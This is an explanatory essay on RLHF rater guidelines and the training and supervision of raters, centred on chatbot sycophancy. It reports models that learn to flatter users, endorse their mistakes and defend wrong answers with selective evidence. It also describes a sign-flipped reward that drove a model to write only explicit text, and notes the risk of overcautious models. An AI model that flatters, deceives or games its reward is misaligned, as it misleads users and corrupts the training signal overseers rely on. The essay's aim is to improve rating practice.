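Anthropic wrote down much less at first. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. The researchers thought human feedback was most valuable where people have complex intuitions that are easy to express but hard to turn into formal rules. They also hoped a large, varied dataset would be as valuable as a smaller one they had checked more intensively.

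This approach has an advantage for an open-ended chatbot, because nobody can write a rule for every request. Its drawback is that people often disagreed. The researchers' choices matched the crowdworkers' only about 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random choices. The researchers called this agreement poor, though they still trained a model that crowdworkers preferred to professional writers about 57 percent of the time.

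Bai and colleagues did give the workers one firm rule about honesty. They told workers that "lying isn't helpful" and to try to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. On a separate page of expanded instructions, they asked workers to check specific claims and to distrust any web link, because the model had no internet access and often invented addresses. Workers still often preferred answers with dead links. The researchers hadn't expected much fact-checking, and they don't report which workers had read the expanded page. Still, a dead link is one of the easiest falsehoods to detect, and the general rule about honesty wasn't enough to stop workers from rewarding it.

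The examples on the expanded page are more precise than the rules. In one, a user with a cat has just bought a dog and wants the two to get along. Anthropic criticized a reply that called them cute and asked for a description, because it was friendly but put off helping. It also objected to a reply that cited a made-up statistic and to one in which the chatbot claimed to have a son, Cody, and passed on his advice. The best reply gave correct advice and recommended seeing a professional if serious problems arose. A worker could learn from these examples that warmth doesn't make up for a lack of substance, but that is only half of what a rule against flattery needs to cover.

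The other half, about contradicting the user, appeared in a message that the researchers sent to selected workers partway through the project. It suggested ways to test the model's honesty, including nonsense questions such as "Why is it important to include machine screws when cooking pasta?" Anthropic wanted the model to reply that nobody should put machine screws in pasta. This rule against accepting false premises concerned absurd ones that no worker believed. Real users tend to be wrong about things that sound reasonable, and raters may be wrong about them too.

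Anthropic also gave workers a way to avoid rewarding the better of two bad answers. If both had serious problems, workers were supposed to click one of the buttons near the middle of the preference scale. The researchers excluded any comparison marked with the weakest available preference from the training data. This option is useful against sycophancy. When both drafts tell the user to take the amoxicillin, the safest rating is one that excludes the pair.

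Anthropic's crowdworkers, like visitors to Chatbot Arena, judged replies to messages they had written themselves. The different patterns of agreement in the two datasets therefore don't show how users differ from outsiders. However, the crowdworkers were paid to think of things to ask, so they probably cared less about the replies than Arena visitors did.

### DeepMind's 23 rules

DeepMind took the opposite approach with Sparrow, a research chatbot that could search the web. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) lists 23 rules, each short enough for a rater to understand without reading the others. They include "Do not make statements which are threatening" and rules against giving financial advice, endorsing conspiracy theories and repeating oneself.

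Raters applied most of these rules in a task DeepMind called adversarial probing. Each rater saw a single rule, tried to make Sparrow break it in conversation, and then judged whether Sparrow had done so, on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The researchers discarded the "unsure" ratings and trained a second reward model on the rest to estimate the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule. Other raters chose the best of several replies, which produced an ordinary preference score.

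Keeping the two kinds of judgment apart lets a laboratory see which rule its chatbot keeps breaking and collect more data on that rule without changing anything else. It couldn't tell from a single overall preference whether a reply lost because it was false, rude or too long.

The laboratory then has to decide how much a broken rule should cost. In one version, Sparrow drafted eight replies and showed the user the one with the highest combined score:

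$$\text{score} = p \times (f_1 \times f_2 \times \dots \times f_{23})^{1/23}$$

Here $p$ is based on how the reply's preference score compares with the average, and can be read as the estimated chance that a rater would prefer the reply to an average one. Each $f$ is the estimated probability that the reply follows one of the rules. An average reply that certainly follows all 23 rules has a $p$ of 0.5, so its score is 0.5. A second reply certainly follows 22 rules but has a 1 percent chance of following the last, so the second factor in its score is $0.01^{1/23}$, or about 0.82. It still scores higher than the average reply if its $p$ is above about 0.61, because 0.61 times 0.82 is about 0.5.

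So a reply that almost certainly broke a rule could still reach the user if raters would choose it over an average reply slightly more than 61 percent of the time. This would be a serious weakness in a rule against flattery, because flattery can raise the preference score while breaking the rule. DeepMind could have given more weight to any rule it thought especially important. Readers can't tell from a company's list of rules how strongly it enforces them.

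The list had no rule against flattery. The closest were rules to say only things that could plausibly be true, not to endorse conspiracy theories, and not to build a relationship with the user. A user's ordinary mistakes are often plausible, so a reply that agreed with them could pass all three. DeepMind had based its rules about harm on published research and its rules about helpfulness on failures it had observed. The researchers warned that the list was far from complete.

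Four of the rules barred Sparrow from claiming a body, a human life history, or feelings and opinions, and from building relationships. In the data for training the rule model, the rule against claiming preferences, feelings, opinions or religious beliefs had the highest violation rate, at 41 percent of 4,302 ratings, and the rule against giving legal advice had the lowest, at 8 percent. Many of those ratings came from people trying to provoke a violation, so the rates don't describe normal use.

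DeepMind also helped raters check facts. When Sparrow had searched the web, raters saw an excerpt of up to about 500 characters beside the reply. Before picking a favorite, they had to say whether each reply was plausible and whether the excerpt supported it. This order makes raters consider accuracy before they decide which reply they like. The check is weaker if the chatbot chooses a misleading source, and the models that Wen and colleagues trained learned to defend wrong answers with selective evidence.

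Short rules didn't always produce consistent ratings. Raters often disagreed about the subtler ones, such as the rule against microaggressions, which are small remarks that convey bias against a marginalized group. Flattery is probably also harder to judge consistently than threats, because people can disagree about whether "What a thoughtful question!" is polite or an attempt to win the user over.

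### What OpenAI asks for now

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version) has direct rules on sycophancy. The model should help users instead of flattering them, and the facts in its answers shouldn't change with how a user phrases a question or the opinion he attaches to it. When a user asks for a critique of his work, the model should give constructive criticism, not just praise.

These rules are written for the model, and a rater can't always apply them from the answer alone. OpenAI assigns each rule a level of authority, and users can waive many of the lower-level ones, sometimes without meaning to. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT to talk like a pirate waives the guideline against swearing. A rater who doesn't know which rules a user can waive may mark down an answer for doing what the user asked.

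It is less clear how closely the document guides the collection of ratings. When OpenAI published the first version in May 2024, it said it intended to use the document as guidelines for researchers and data labelers working on RLHF, but had not yet used that version. By October 2025, OpenAI was training its models to follow the principles, but acknowledged that the models in its products did not yet fully reflect them and that the public version might not include every detail. We can't tell from these statements how much of the text raters see, or in what form.

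A leak in September 2026 gave outsiders more detail. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) reported for the technology site 404 Media that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and critique the replies. He had seen internal documents that showed contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop anthropomorphizing itself (describing itself as if it were human). A later section covers the project's privacy problems.

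According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a summary of Cox's report, a contractor first writes down what the user was trying to accomplish, then critiques several versions of the reply and scores them from one to seven. Writing down the goal first is a good defense against flattery because it gives the contractor a standard for judging the reply. If the contractor writes "wants to know whether the business plan will work", praise alone doesn't meet that standard. The step helps less if the contractor writes "wants reassurance about the business plan", and many conversations would support either summary.

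The contractors were also supposed to steer ChatGPT toward fewer emojis, less "AI-speak" and more restrained, professional language. Because raters can easily spot things like emojis, such style rules are much easier to apply than a rule against sycophancy, but they might create a false sense of progress. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, answers that took the user's side were about equally harmful whether their style was warm or machine-like. A reply could follow every style rule and still be sycophantic, for example by calmly assuring a man that he was right to read his wife's messages.

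A single score makes flattery harder to detect. Suppose a contractor gives one reply a five after taking off a point for emojis and a point for agreeing with a mistake. A second reply also gets a five because it is correct but too long and full of jargon. Only the written critiques show that the first reply contained a falsehood. The published accounts don't explain how OpenAI uses the critiques in training.

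Contractors also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a short user profile made unwarranted agreement more common. The summary could help contractors notice when an answer panders to the user's known opinions, but it could also make such an answer seem thoughtful and personal. A good instruction would tell contractors to use the summary to check whether the answer fits the user's circumstances, such as an allergy or a budget, and not whether it fits his beliefs.

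IBTimes Australia reports that one contractor told 404 Media the guidelines changed often and had sometimes contradicted one another. This single account resembles what Ouyang and colleagues described in 2022, though their team was small enough to discuss problems directly. The leaked materials don't identify the model that the ratings help train, according to The Insider's Russian-language summary, *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*. Outsiders therefore can't compare the rules with a particular model's behavior, and nobody has published evidence that the project made ChatGPT less sycophantic.

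### When one rule undermines another

Most companies that want less flattery also want less lecturing, but a rule against lecturing can lead raters to penalize honest answers. Business Insider reported that raters on Mint, a Google project run through Scale AI's freelance platform Outlier, had to mark down "preachy" answers, including ones that urged users to change their view.

Google had good reason to want such a rule. Chatbots that moralize are irritating, and they often lecture people who have done nothing wrong. If someone asks how to grill a steak and the answer includes a paragraph on the climate, a rater can mark it down without making the chatbot less honest.

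Other cases are different, such as when a mother asks whether she was wrong to read her daughter's diary. An answer that says yes and suggests an apology urges her to change her view, but it also gives the verdict she asked for. If raters mark it down as preachy, they favor the answer that takes her side, and Cheng and colleagues found that such answers made people less willing to apologize. The amoxicillin question is an even clearer case, because the most useful thing an answer can do is persuade the user to abandon his belief about antibiotics.

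A rule about preachiness is therefore safe only if it separates unrequested moral commentary from factual corrections and from judgments the user asked for. It should also separate tone from content. Suppose one answer to the diary question gently tells the mother that she was wrong, another tells her so smugly, and a third assures her that any good parent would have done the same. If she was wrong, raters should rank the gentle answer first, the smug one second and the reassuring one last. A rater who has learned only that preachy answers are bad will rank the smug one last.

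Some cases will remain unclear however the instructions are worded. For example, a user might ask for help with a speech against a new tax and get an answer that includes two paragraphs on the tax's benefits. Those paragraphs might help him prepare for hostile questions, or they might just argue with him. Raters will disagree about this, and the instructions should probably let them mark two answers as tied.

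A loosely worded rule against preachiness is most dangerous where raters already tend to prefer answers that agree with them, as visitors to Chatbot Arena did when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter. The rule reinforces that preference by giving raters who dislike an honest answer an official reason to reject it.

The published rules from 2022 contain milder versions of the same conflict. Anthropic told its workers that the AI should always be polite and friendly, and a rater could feel that contradicting someone is neither. InstructGPT's raters had to note whether an output expressed moral judgment, which an honest answer about the diary would do. Sparrow was not allowed to claim opinions, so a strict rater might have objected to "I don't think that's right" while accepting "That's incorrect". Each of these rules leaves the rater to decide what to do when a user is wrong, though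 none was written to protect flattery. A sentence giving accuracy priority over tone would have settled most of the cases.

### Bad rules and missing rules

Raters can also produce harmful data by following their instructions. In August 2025, Reuters revealed internal Meta standards that defined acceptable chatbot behavior for the staff and contractors who built and trained the company's products. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, which permitted chatbots to engage children in romantic or sensual conversations. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

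No check on raters would have caught this, because an auditor who compared the ratings with the standards would have marked a rater who accepted such a conversation as correct. Training on the standards would have spread the problem further. Someone has to review the rules themselves and should have the authority to reject them. Approval by several departments evidently wasn't enough at Meta, so a company should at least record who approved each rule and why.

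The second kind of failure comes from what a company leaves out of its instructions. OpenAI researchers gave an example in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). In an early experiment, raters compared answers to users who had mentioned self-harm. Some favored answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't have helped people in other countries. The instructions hadn't told them to consider where the user lived. The researchers warned that imprecise instructions could also make a model too cautious or give it a judgmental style.

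Raters fill such gaps with their own habits. With flattery, the habit is often courtesy, such as praising a friend's poem or not correcting a stranger who is upset. These are decent instincts, but a rater who has no rule about flattery may apply them to thousands of answers. If a company's only instruction is "be honest and kind", raters have to decide for themselves which to give up when an answer can't be both.

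### A sample rule and three tests

The following rule is an invented illustration of how a company might fill the gap.

> *Sycophancy.* Judge as a well-informed outsider, not as the user. Before comparing the answers, decide what a good answer would say if the user had given no opinion and had no stake in the result. Prefer the answer whose content is closer to that. Mark down an answer that accepts a false claim, praises work more than it deserves, or takes the user's side without good grounds. Do not mark down agreement that the facts support, praise that the work has earned, or kindness. Do not reward disagreement for its own sake. Use tone as a tiebreaker only when the answers' content is equally sound. Check any claim you are unsure of, and skip the item if you still cannot tell.

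The first test is for false agreement. A user writes, "Lightning never strikes the same place twice, so the old oak by our house is safe now, right?" Answer A says, "Right, and what a relief that must be! You can stop worrying about it." Answer B says, "No, that's a myth. Lightning can hit the same tree again, and the first strike may have weakened it." If the user had asked only whether the tree was safe, a good answer would have mentioned both dangers. B is closer to that answer, so the rater should choose B. B is more abrupt, but the rater may consider tone only when the content is equally sound.

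As an example of inflated praise, suppose a user asks for feedback on a plan for a café that shows a profit of \$3,000 a month but leaves out rent, which the user mentions elsewhere will be \$4,000. Answer A calls the plan "impressive and ready for investors" and suggests a nicer font. Answer B praises the menu, then points out that the rent turns the profit into a loss of \$1,000 a month. B is again the better answer, and its praise for the menu is fine if the menu is good. The rater can find the error by reading the plan carefully, but only if she looks for it before the compliments persuade her that the plan is sound.

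A crude rule against agreeing with users would penalize answers that agree because the user is right. For example, a user writes, "I told my son that the Earth is closer to the sun in January than in July, and he laughed at me. I was right, wasn't I?" Answer A says, "You were right. The Earth is closest to the sun in early January, and the seasons come from the tilt of its axis." Answer B says, "It's more complicated than that, and you both have a point." A rater who has just completed a course on sycophancy might distrust A because it agrees with a user who is seeking support. But the rater should prefer A, because the user is right and A explains why, while B casts doubt on a correct claim.

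Any set of instructions should include pairs like this one. Raters already tend to choose the more agreeable answer when the user is right about a fact, and they should keep doing so. If a company tried to prevent flattery by teaching raters to penalize all agreement, its chatbot would quibble with users even when they were right.

The rule depends heavily on its second sentence, because a rater who doesn't know what a good answer would say has no standard to apply. Permission to check and to skip helps only if she realizes she is unsure, and well-written falsehoods convinced many of the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

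The rule also needs an addition for users who ask for encouragement. Someone who writes, "I go on stage in five minutes, please just tell me I can do this" doesn't want notes on his second verse right then, and a chatbot that gives them has misread the request. But he hasn't asked for false information. "You've rehearsed this for weeks, so go and enjoy it" gives him what he wants, as long as he has mentioned the rehearsals. "You're the best singer of your generation" would still be inaccurate, even though he is nervous.

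## How are raters chosen, trained and supervised, and does training work?

The best-documented rater programs turn away many applicants, teach the rest with worked examples and feedback, and keep checking their work. Training changes how people rate, at least on simple tasks. It is still unknown whether training makes them less likely to reward flattery, because these programs taught raters to judge summaries, general helpfulness or safety.

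Most of the detail comes from research projects between 2019 and 2023, so it describes past practice. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, nobody has released an open model together with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders mostly can't tell whether a contractor who rates ChatGPT or Claude today gets an hour or a week of training.

### Choosing the raters

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023), a study of how the makers of text datasets manage quality, distinguishes three practices that companies easily confuse. A qualification filter admits people by criteria such as native language, location or past acceptance rates. A qualification test has them do a sample of the work, and training tries to make them better at it. A company could advertise "qualified raters" after using only the filter,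 which doesn't measure how they would judge a flattering answer.

OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT went further. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs, and wrote answers to delicate prompts. They also named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. Ouyang and colleagues looked for 75 percent agreement with their own labels on the flags and rankings, and an average grade of 6 on a scale of 1 to 7 for the written answers, which they graded themselves. These cutoffs were soft, and the final choice was subjective.

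The screening test favored people who notice offensive content but gave OpenAI little information about who would notice flattery. Its effect on the ratings is unclear. A second group of raters, from the same suppliers but not screened, agreed with one another 77 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the screened group. This result gives no sign that screening made raters more consistent, though raters can agree without judging well.

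In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) at Peking University set a stricter test. A local supplier assembled about 200 candidates with good English. To pass, they had to match the researchers' answer key at least 90 percent of the time, and 70 did. The team had considered Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, but wanted a supplier it could meet in person.

A 90 percent pass mark is unreliable if the test is short. A candidate whose true accuracy is 80 percent has about a 21 percent chance of getting at least 18 of 20 questions right, but less than a 1 percent chance of getting at least 90 of 100 right.

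A candidate who always rejects the more agreeable answer would get full marks on a sycophancy test in which every user is wrong, but only 50 percent if the user is right in half the questions. The entrance test should therefore include items like the one about the Earth's distance from the sun in January, as well as those about lightning and antibiotics.

Laboratories might reduce sycophancy by having someone other than the prompt's author rate the answers, but Lambert points out that this isn't practical in long conversations, because an answer has to be chosen before the prompt's author can write the next message.

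### Teaching the rules

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of rater training. The OpenAI researchers trained a model to write short summaries of Reddit posts. They drafted instructions for a large group of raters only after comparing many summaries themselves, hiring a few raters to do the same, and discussing the disagreements. The instructions for scoring summaries included answers to questions the first raters had asked.

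The instructions for comparing summaries listed six qualities, generally with the more important ones first. Accuracy came third, after capturing the essence of the post and expressing it clearly. The researchers added that there was no fixed rule for trading these qualities off against each other, and that doing so was "something you'll pick up through practice and feedback".

In an earlier OpenAI project, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), raters who judged story continuations also studied about 50 comparisons that the researchers had labeled. The researchers warn that their printed instructions don't completely define the task. An outsider who had a company's rating instructions but not its practice items would be missing part of the rules.

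Stiennon and colleagues then gave new raters paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some comparisons, raters immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept raters who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers.

Explanations of why an answer is correct deserve more attention than they usually get. Suppose a trainee picks the answer that gushes over the café plan, which leaves out \$4,000 of rent. If she learns only that the other answer was correct, she may conclude that she should prefer critical answers. Telling her about the missing rent as well shows her that she should check the sums next time.

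A speed requirement suits summaries, because the rater has everything she needs on the screen. It could backfire when answers may be sycophantic, since a rater who looks up a claim, such as whether lightning can strike the same place twice, will be slower than one who judges by tone. Stiennon and colleagues did at least pay raters by the hour rather than per comparison.

Some criteria need teaching because they feel unnatural. Dai and colleagues asked raters to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. Early talks with the supplier's team suggested that raters might struggle to keep the two apart, so the researchers wrote one guide to their 14 categories of harm and another explaining the difference between the rankings. Raters who judge flattery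 face a similar problem, because they have to mark down answers even when they find them pleasant.

A hiring exam given before training selects people who already judge as the researchers do, while one given after training selects people who can learn to. Artemova, Tsvigun and colleagues (2024), in *Hands-On Tutorial*, list "onboarding, exams & training" as one part of setting up a labeling project. Most of them work for Toloka, a supplier, so exams and training are evidently familiar in the trade, but their outline contains no results.

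Researchers can train raters closely on a small budget. *Controlled Text Reduction* describes a 2022 project on documents and their summaries that cost about \$1,400 in all. The researchers ran paid qualification rounds of up to 30 minutes, showed a 20-minute video about their software, and reviewed everyone's work after each round. Of the 15 people who began the training, 11 completed it. A laboratory with thousands of raters can't have its researchers read every practice item, so it has to delegate the teaching to supervisors, who may have learned the rules only a week earlier.

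### Supervision after the exam

Ziegler and colleagues collected many of their ratings while the model was training, so that raters judged its newest output. This made supervision difficult because, by the time their supplier, Scale AI, had identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have been trained on that rater's work. Stiennon and colleagues instead sent out work in large batches, which gave them time to check the ratings before using them.

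They also answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, held office hours, and sometimes talked through disagreements in one-to-one video calls. Other raters also judged between 10 and 20 percent of each rater's comparisons, so the team could show people where they had differed. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), another OpenAI project, a second rater often critiqued the first one's work, and the first could reply.

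Discussion greatly increases agreement. The researchers on Stiennon's team agreed about 65 percent of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80 percent on the easiest, but about 95 percent of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Some of that gain must be real learning, as when one person points out a false statement that another has missed. Some of it may be deference to whoever speaks first or most confidently. A laboratory could tell these apart more easily if each rater recorded a choice and a reason before the discussion.

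Dai and colleagues added a second layer of review. The supplier's quality team reviewed each finished batch, and the researchers then checked at least 10 percent of it. They accepted the batch if they agreed with 90 percent or more of what they sampled. Two researchers had to approve a rejection. The quality team also collected raters' questions and took them to meetings with the researchers, sometimes daily.

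This is a demanding routine by the standards of the field, but it can miss a rare fault. For example, if 50 of the 1,000 comparisons in a batch offered a choice between a flattering answer and an honest one, a sample of 100 would include about five of them. If the rater chose flattery every time but judged everything else perfectly, the researchers would agree with about 95 percent of the sample and accept the batch. Reviewers who care about flattery have to search specifically for those comparisons.

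NVIDIA has made most of the more recent disclosures. Its HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent published collections of human preferences, according to Lambert. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), Scale AI supplied about 1,000 raters in the United States, compared with 200 for *HelpSteer* (2023). At least two people reviewed each annotation. Scale AI removed the work of raters it considered "untrusted" or who consistently disagreed with others. In total, Scale AI and the researchers excluded about half of all annotations. The final dataset has 21,362 rated answers.

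Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the raters with poorer agreement didn't help their reward model. Comparisons that raters had marked with low confidence were less useful than the others, but keeping them was still better than dropping them. The two teams' tasks differ too much to say which team was right about discarding work. A laboratory could find out for its own data by training one reward model on all the comparisons and another on the filtered set.

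*HelpSteer3* (2025) covers work by more than 7,000 raters in over 80 regions, who commented on answers. Other people then used the comments to edit the answers. The researchers considered certain outlying ratings likely to be mistakes, such as when one person finds an answer slightly helpful and four find it perfectly helpful. They will usually be right, but if the answer contains a well-written falsehood, the person who gave the lower rating may be the only one who checked it. A laboratory would do better to read her comment before removing her rating, because removing it, or eventually removing her, teaches the other raters to trust polished writing.

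Retraining after a rule change is the least documented step, even though guidelines change often, judging by a contractor who spoke to 404 Media about OpenAI's Project Lily. Stiennon and colleagues used a method that would help. In most batches, they had raters compare summaries from one unchanging model with summaries written by people, and they tracked how often raters preferred each. A change in that rate would have suggested that raters' standards were drifting, but it stayed roughly constant.

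A company could use the same method to see whether retraining has worked. Suppose raters choose the flattering answer in 60 percent of a fixed set of comparisons, and the company then introduces a rule against flattery and retrains the raters on it. If the figure is still 60 percent a month later, the retraining has not changed their choices. If they have begun to reject deserved praise in a second fixed set, the retraining went too far.

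### Does training change judgments?

OpenAI's two summary projects suggest that training raters works. In the 2019 project, raters picked the best of four summaries, and the resulting model copied whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time for news articles. Raters preferred its Reddit summaries to the posters' own 96 percent of the time. Ziegler and colleagues had told raters to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy but had not mentioned copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate and easy to check, so raters who favored them could work fast.

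On Reddit posts, these raters agreed with one another 46 percent of the time and with a researcher only 38 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. They seem to have shared a standard that differed from the researchers'. A team of raters could similarly come to share a preference for flattery if they all learned that warm answers are a safe and quick choice.

A year later, after the close supervision described above, raters agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time on the comparisons with the most researcher labels, and about 73 percent of the time across the training data. Raters chose between two summaries, so guessing would produce 50 percent agreement. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement, agreement between raters and researchers rose from 17 in 2019 to between 46 and 54 in 2020. Agreement among the researchers themselves changed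 little, from 48 in 2019 to 46 in 2020.

That is a big improvement, but it can't all be credited to training, because the second team also changed how it collected data, recruited through more channels and fired its weakest raters. Closer agreement with the researchers also doesn't prove that the ratings were better in any other way.

Changing the question can sometimes improve ratings as much as training the raters. Dai and colleagues found that raters agreed with one another 61.65 percent of the time when asked for one overall preference, but 69.00 percent on helpfulness and 66.53 percent on harmlessness when asked about each separately. In the researchers' spot checks, agreement was at least 90 percent with separate questions and below 80 percent with the single one. DeepMind applied a similar idea to accuracy by asking Sparrow's raters about plausibility before preference.

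*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested rater training in an experiment with random assignment and a control group. The raters judged short trips by a delivery vehicle on a grid rather than a chatbot's answers. The vehicle lost one point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching the goal. Raters saw two trips with the same start and length and said which they preferred.

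An algorithm that learns from such choices has to assume something about how people make them. It might assume that they add up the points earned during the trip, a total known as the partial return. Or it might assume that they judge the decisions, by asking how far the trip fell short of the best possible play. The second quantity is called regret:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

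Here $V^*(s_t)$ is the most the vehicle could still earn from its position at step $t$, and $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the most it could still earn given the move it made. The two are equal when the move is perfect, so a perfect move adds nothing to regret.

In an invented example, partial return and regret rank two trips differently. The vehicle starts six moves from the goal, so its best possible score is 50 minus 6, or 44 points. On trip A it drives three moves in the wrong direction and picks up a coin. On trip B it drives three moves toward the goal. A has earned −2 points so far and B −3, so A has the higher partial return. But A is now nine moves from the goal and can finish with at most 39 points, while B can still reach 44. A therefore has a regret of 5 and B has none.

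Both assumptions use the same formula that a chatbot's reward model uses to turn reward gaps into probabilities. Applied literally, the formula predicts that 73 percent of raters will prefer A under partial return, and fewer than 1 percent under regret. If the algorithm is built on one assumption and raters judge by the other, it will learn the wrong rewards even from honest answers.

The researchers taught one group to use partial return and another to use regret. Participants learned to calculate their assigned measure, studied a detailed example, practiced with feedback, and then rated 50 pairs. A control group learned the game but neither method. Each group had ten people. Each trained group's choices fit its assigned method significantly better than the control group's did.

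Ratings from the regret group led the algorithm to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's ratings did. Ratings from the partial-return group led to comparatively poor driving, although those raters had done exactly as they were taught. The researchers conclude that all their training produced better-aligned rewards, but their results for the partial-return group contradict this. They attribute that group's poor result to a technical weakness of partial return as a basis for learning. The result matters for anyone designing a course on sycophancy, because successfully training raters in a bad rule makes the data worse.

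A follow-up tested whether the training carried over to a spaceship game with different rewards. Training in partial return still shifted raters' choices. Training in regret did not, possibly because the calculation tired participants, who reported more trouble focusing. They also had less room to improve, since untrained raters' choices already fitted regret fairly well.

The team also tried changing only the question, with nine people in each group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly toward partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a later version of the game that included chance, a question meant to encourage one way of judging significantly shifted people toward another. Companies that reword a rating question should therefore test the new wording before relying on it.

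The experiment is good evidence that people can learn to rate by a standard that isn't their own, but much weaker evidence about rating chatbots. The groups were small, participants rated straight after their training, and the researchers replaced people who failed checks of attention and understanding. The trained groups also saw differently worded questions, so the wording may account for part of the effect. The researchers had taught everyone exactly what each move was worth, but a rater comparing two answers about drug interactions has no such values to go by. The grid game also didn't test how raters respond to answers written to win them over.

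None of these experiments trained raters to spot sycophancy. The closest evidence is discouraging. Wen and colleagues gave evaluators practice examples and paid them for accuracy, but they were still fooled by well-argued falsehoods. However, the practice was for a general task and didn't cover flattery.

A direct test of training would be fairly inexpensive. A laboratory could randomly assign new raters to a course on sycophancy or to an equally long course on another subject, such as formatting. Some weeks later, both groups would rate the same comparisons on topics that neither course had covered, including some in which the user is right. The laboratory would then train a reward model on each group's ratings and see which model scored flattery higher.

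### Whose preferences are left?

The more thoroughly a company trains its raters, the less their ratings reveal about what people outside the company prefer. Stiennon and colleagues openly wanted summaries that were good "according to our judgments", and hired raters because they couldn't make all the comparisons themselves. Of the 21 raters who answered a survey, 45 percent were American and 30 percent Filipino, and none was over 59. The researchers argued that the people affected by a model should be represented among its raters. But a varied workforce adds little variety to the data if raters must agree with the same few researchers to keep their jobs.

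Dai and colleagues didn't ask raters for 100 percent agreement with the research team's judgments, because that was unrealistic and expensive and would have risked adding the team's biases to the data.

The objection holds for matters of taste but not for matters of fact. Stiennon's raters split over one comparison that involved both. A woman had written on Reddit that she was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress because she might cry about not having a mother and offend her future mother-in-law. One summary included doubts about trying on dresses, which she had never expressed, but also covered her worries about the bridal party. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and giving offense. Four raters chose the first summary and three chose the second.

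Whether she expressed those doubts is a matter of fact, so a rater who missed the error needs correcting, whatever the rater's background. How much extra coverage makes up for a small inaccuracy is partly a matter of taste, and a company that wants all its raters to give the same answer should admit that it's making a choice. Training can teach every rater to find the error while leaving them free to disagree about which summary is more useful.

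For sycophancy, the line between fact and preference is often clear. Antibiotics don't cure colds in any country, but people reasonably differ on whether an answer should open with a sympathetic sentence, so an exam shouldn't mark either preference as wrong.

Moral questions are harder, because whether a mother was wrong to read her daughter's diary is neither a plain fact nor just a matter of taste. A company can teach raters a procedure for judging such answers without dictating the verdict. If the mother asked the question, raters could consider whether the conclusion would have been the same had the daughter asked. An answer that favors whoever is asking fails that test, regardless of the rater's own view.

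Even without training, ratings are an imperfect record of public opinion. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people changed their ratings when they thought a system would learn from them, and sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it a norm. Their own results show that the wording of a question can shift people's choices, so a company that doesn't train its raters still influences them through the screen it designs.

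*HelpSteer3* favors feedback from three people over feedback from one, because different people notice different faults even when they give an answer similar overall scores. To keep real disagreement in the data, a laboratory can store every rater's vote and reason, and treat a split over tone differently from a split over whether a claim is true. But the laboratory decides which kind of split it is, so it could present its own tastes as facts. An outsider would need to see the training items and their official answers to catch this.

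### The power to stop a run

Raters sometimes notice a problem before anyone else. In one project, Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue stories in a positive tone, but a programming error flipped the sign of the reward, so the model was rewarded for what raters liked least. The error also flipped the sign of the penalty that keeps a model close to ordinary language, so the text stayed fluent. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish.

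Raters had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, but the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening of the story. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

The raters had followed their instructions, and the more closely they did so, the more clearly their choices showed the model what to produce. A rater who can only choose between continuations cannot report that the training has gone wrong. Ziegler and colleagues thought a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which factory workers pull to stop the production line, could have prevented the episode by letting any rater halt the training.

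Raters who work on weekly batches usually can't watch a model train, so their equivalent would be the power to hold back a batch or suspend a rule. For example, a rater might notice that an instruction to mark down "preachy" answers is making her reject corrections about antibiotics. She should be able to set those items aside until someone who can change the instruction replies.

Some raters have had ways to complain. According to *HelpSteer*, Scale AI offered its contractors round-the-clock support, moderated discussion groups and an anonymous "speak up" hotline, and its own support team reviewed their concerns. That may work for a dispute about pay, but a complaint about a flawed rating rule has to reach the laboratory that wrote it. Stiennon and colleagues let raters object to a question or explain a choice on the rating screen, and talk to the researchers directly in the chat room.

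A channel for objections is of limited use if raters are afraid to use it. Stiennon and colleagues fired their lowest-performing raters and measured quality partly by agreement with the researchers. Scale AI discarded work from people who kept disagreeing with others. Under such rules, a rater who thinks the official answer is flattery has a good reason to choose it anyway. To encourage objections, a laboratory can leave disputed items out of a rater's score until someone has reviewed her objection, and tell her what it decided.

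## How can a laboratory tell whether a rater is doing the job?

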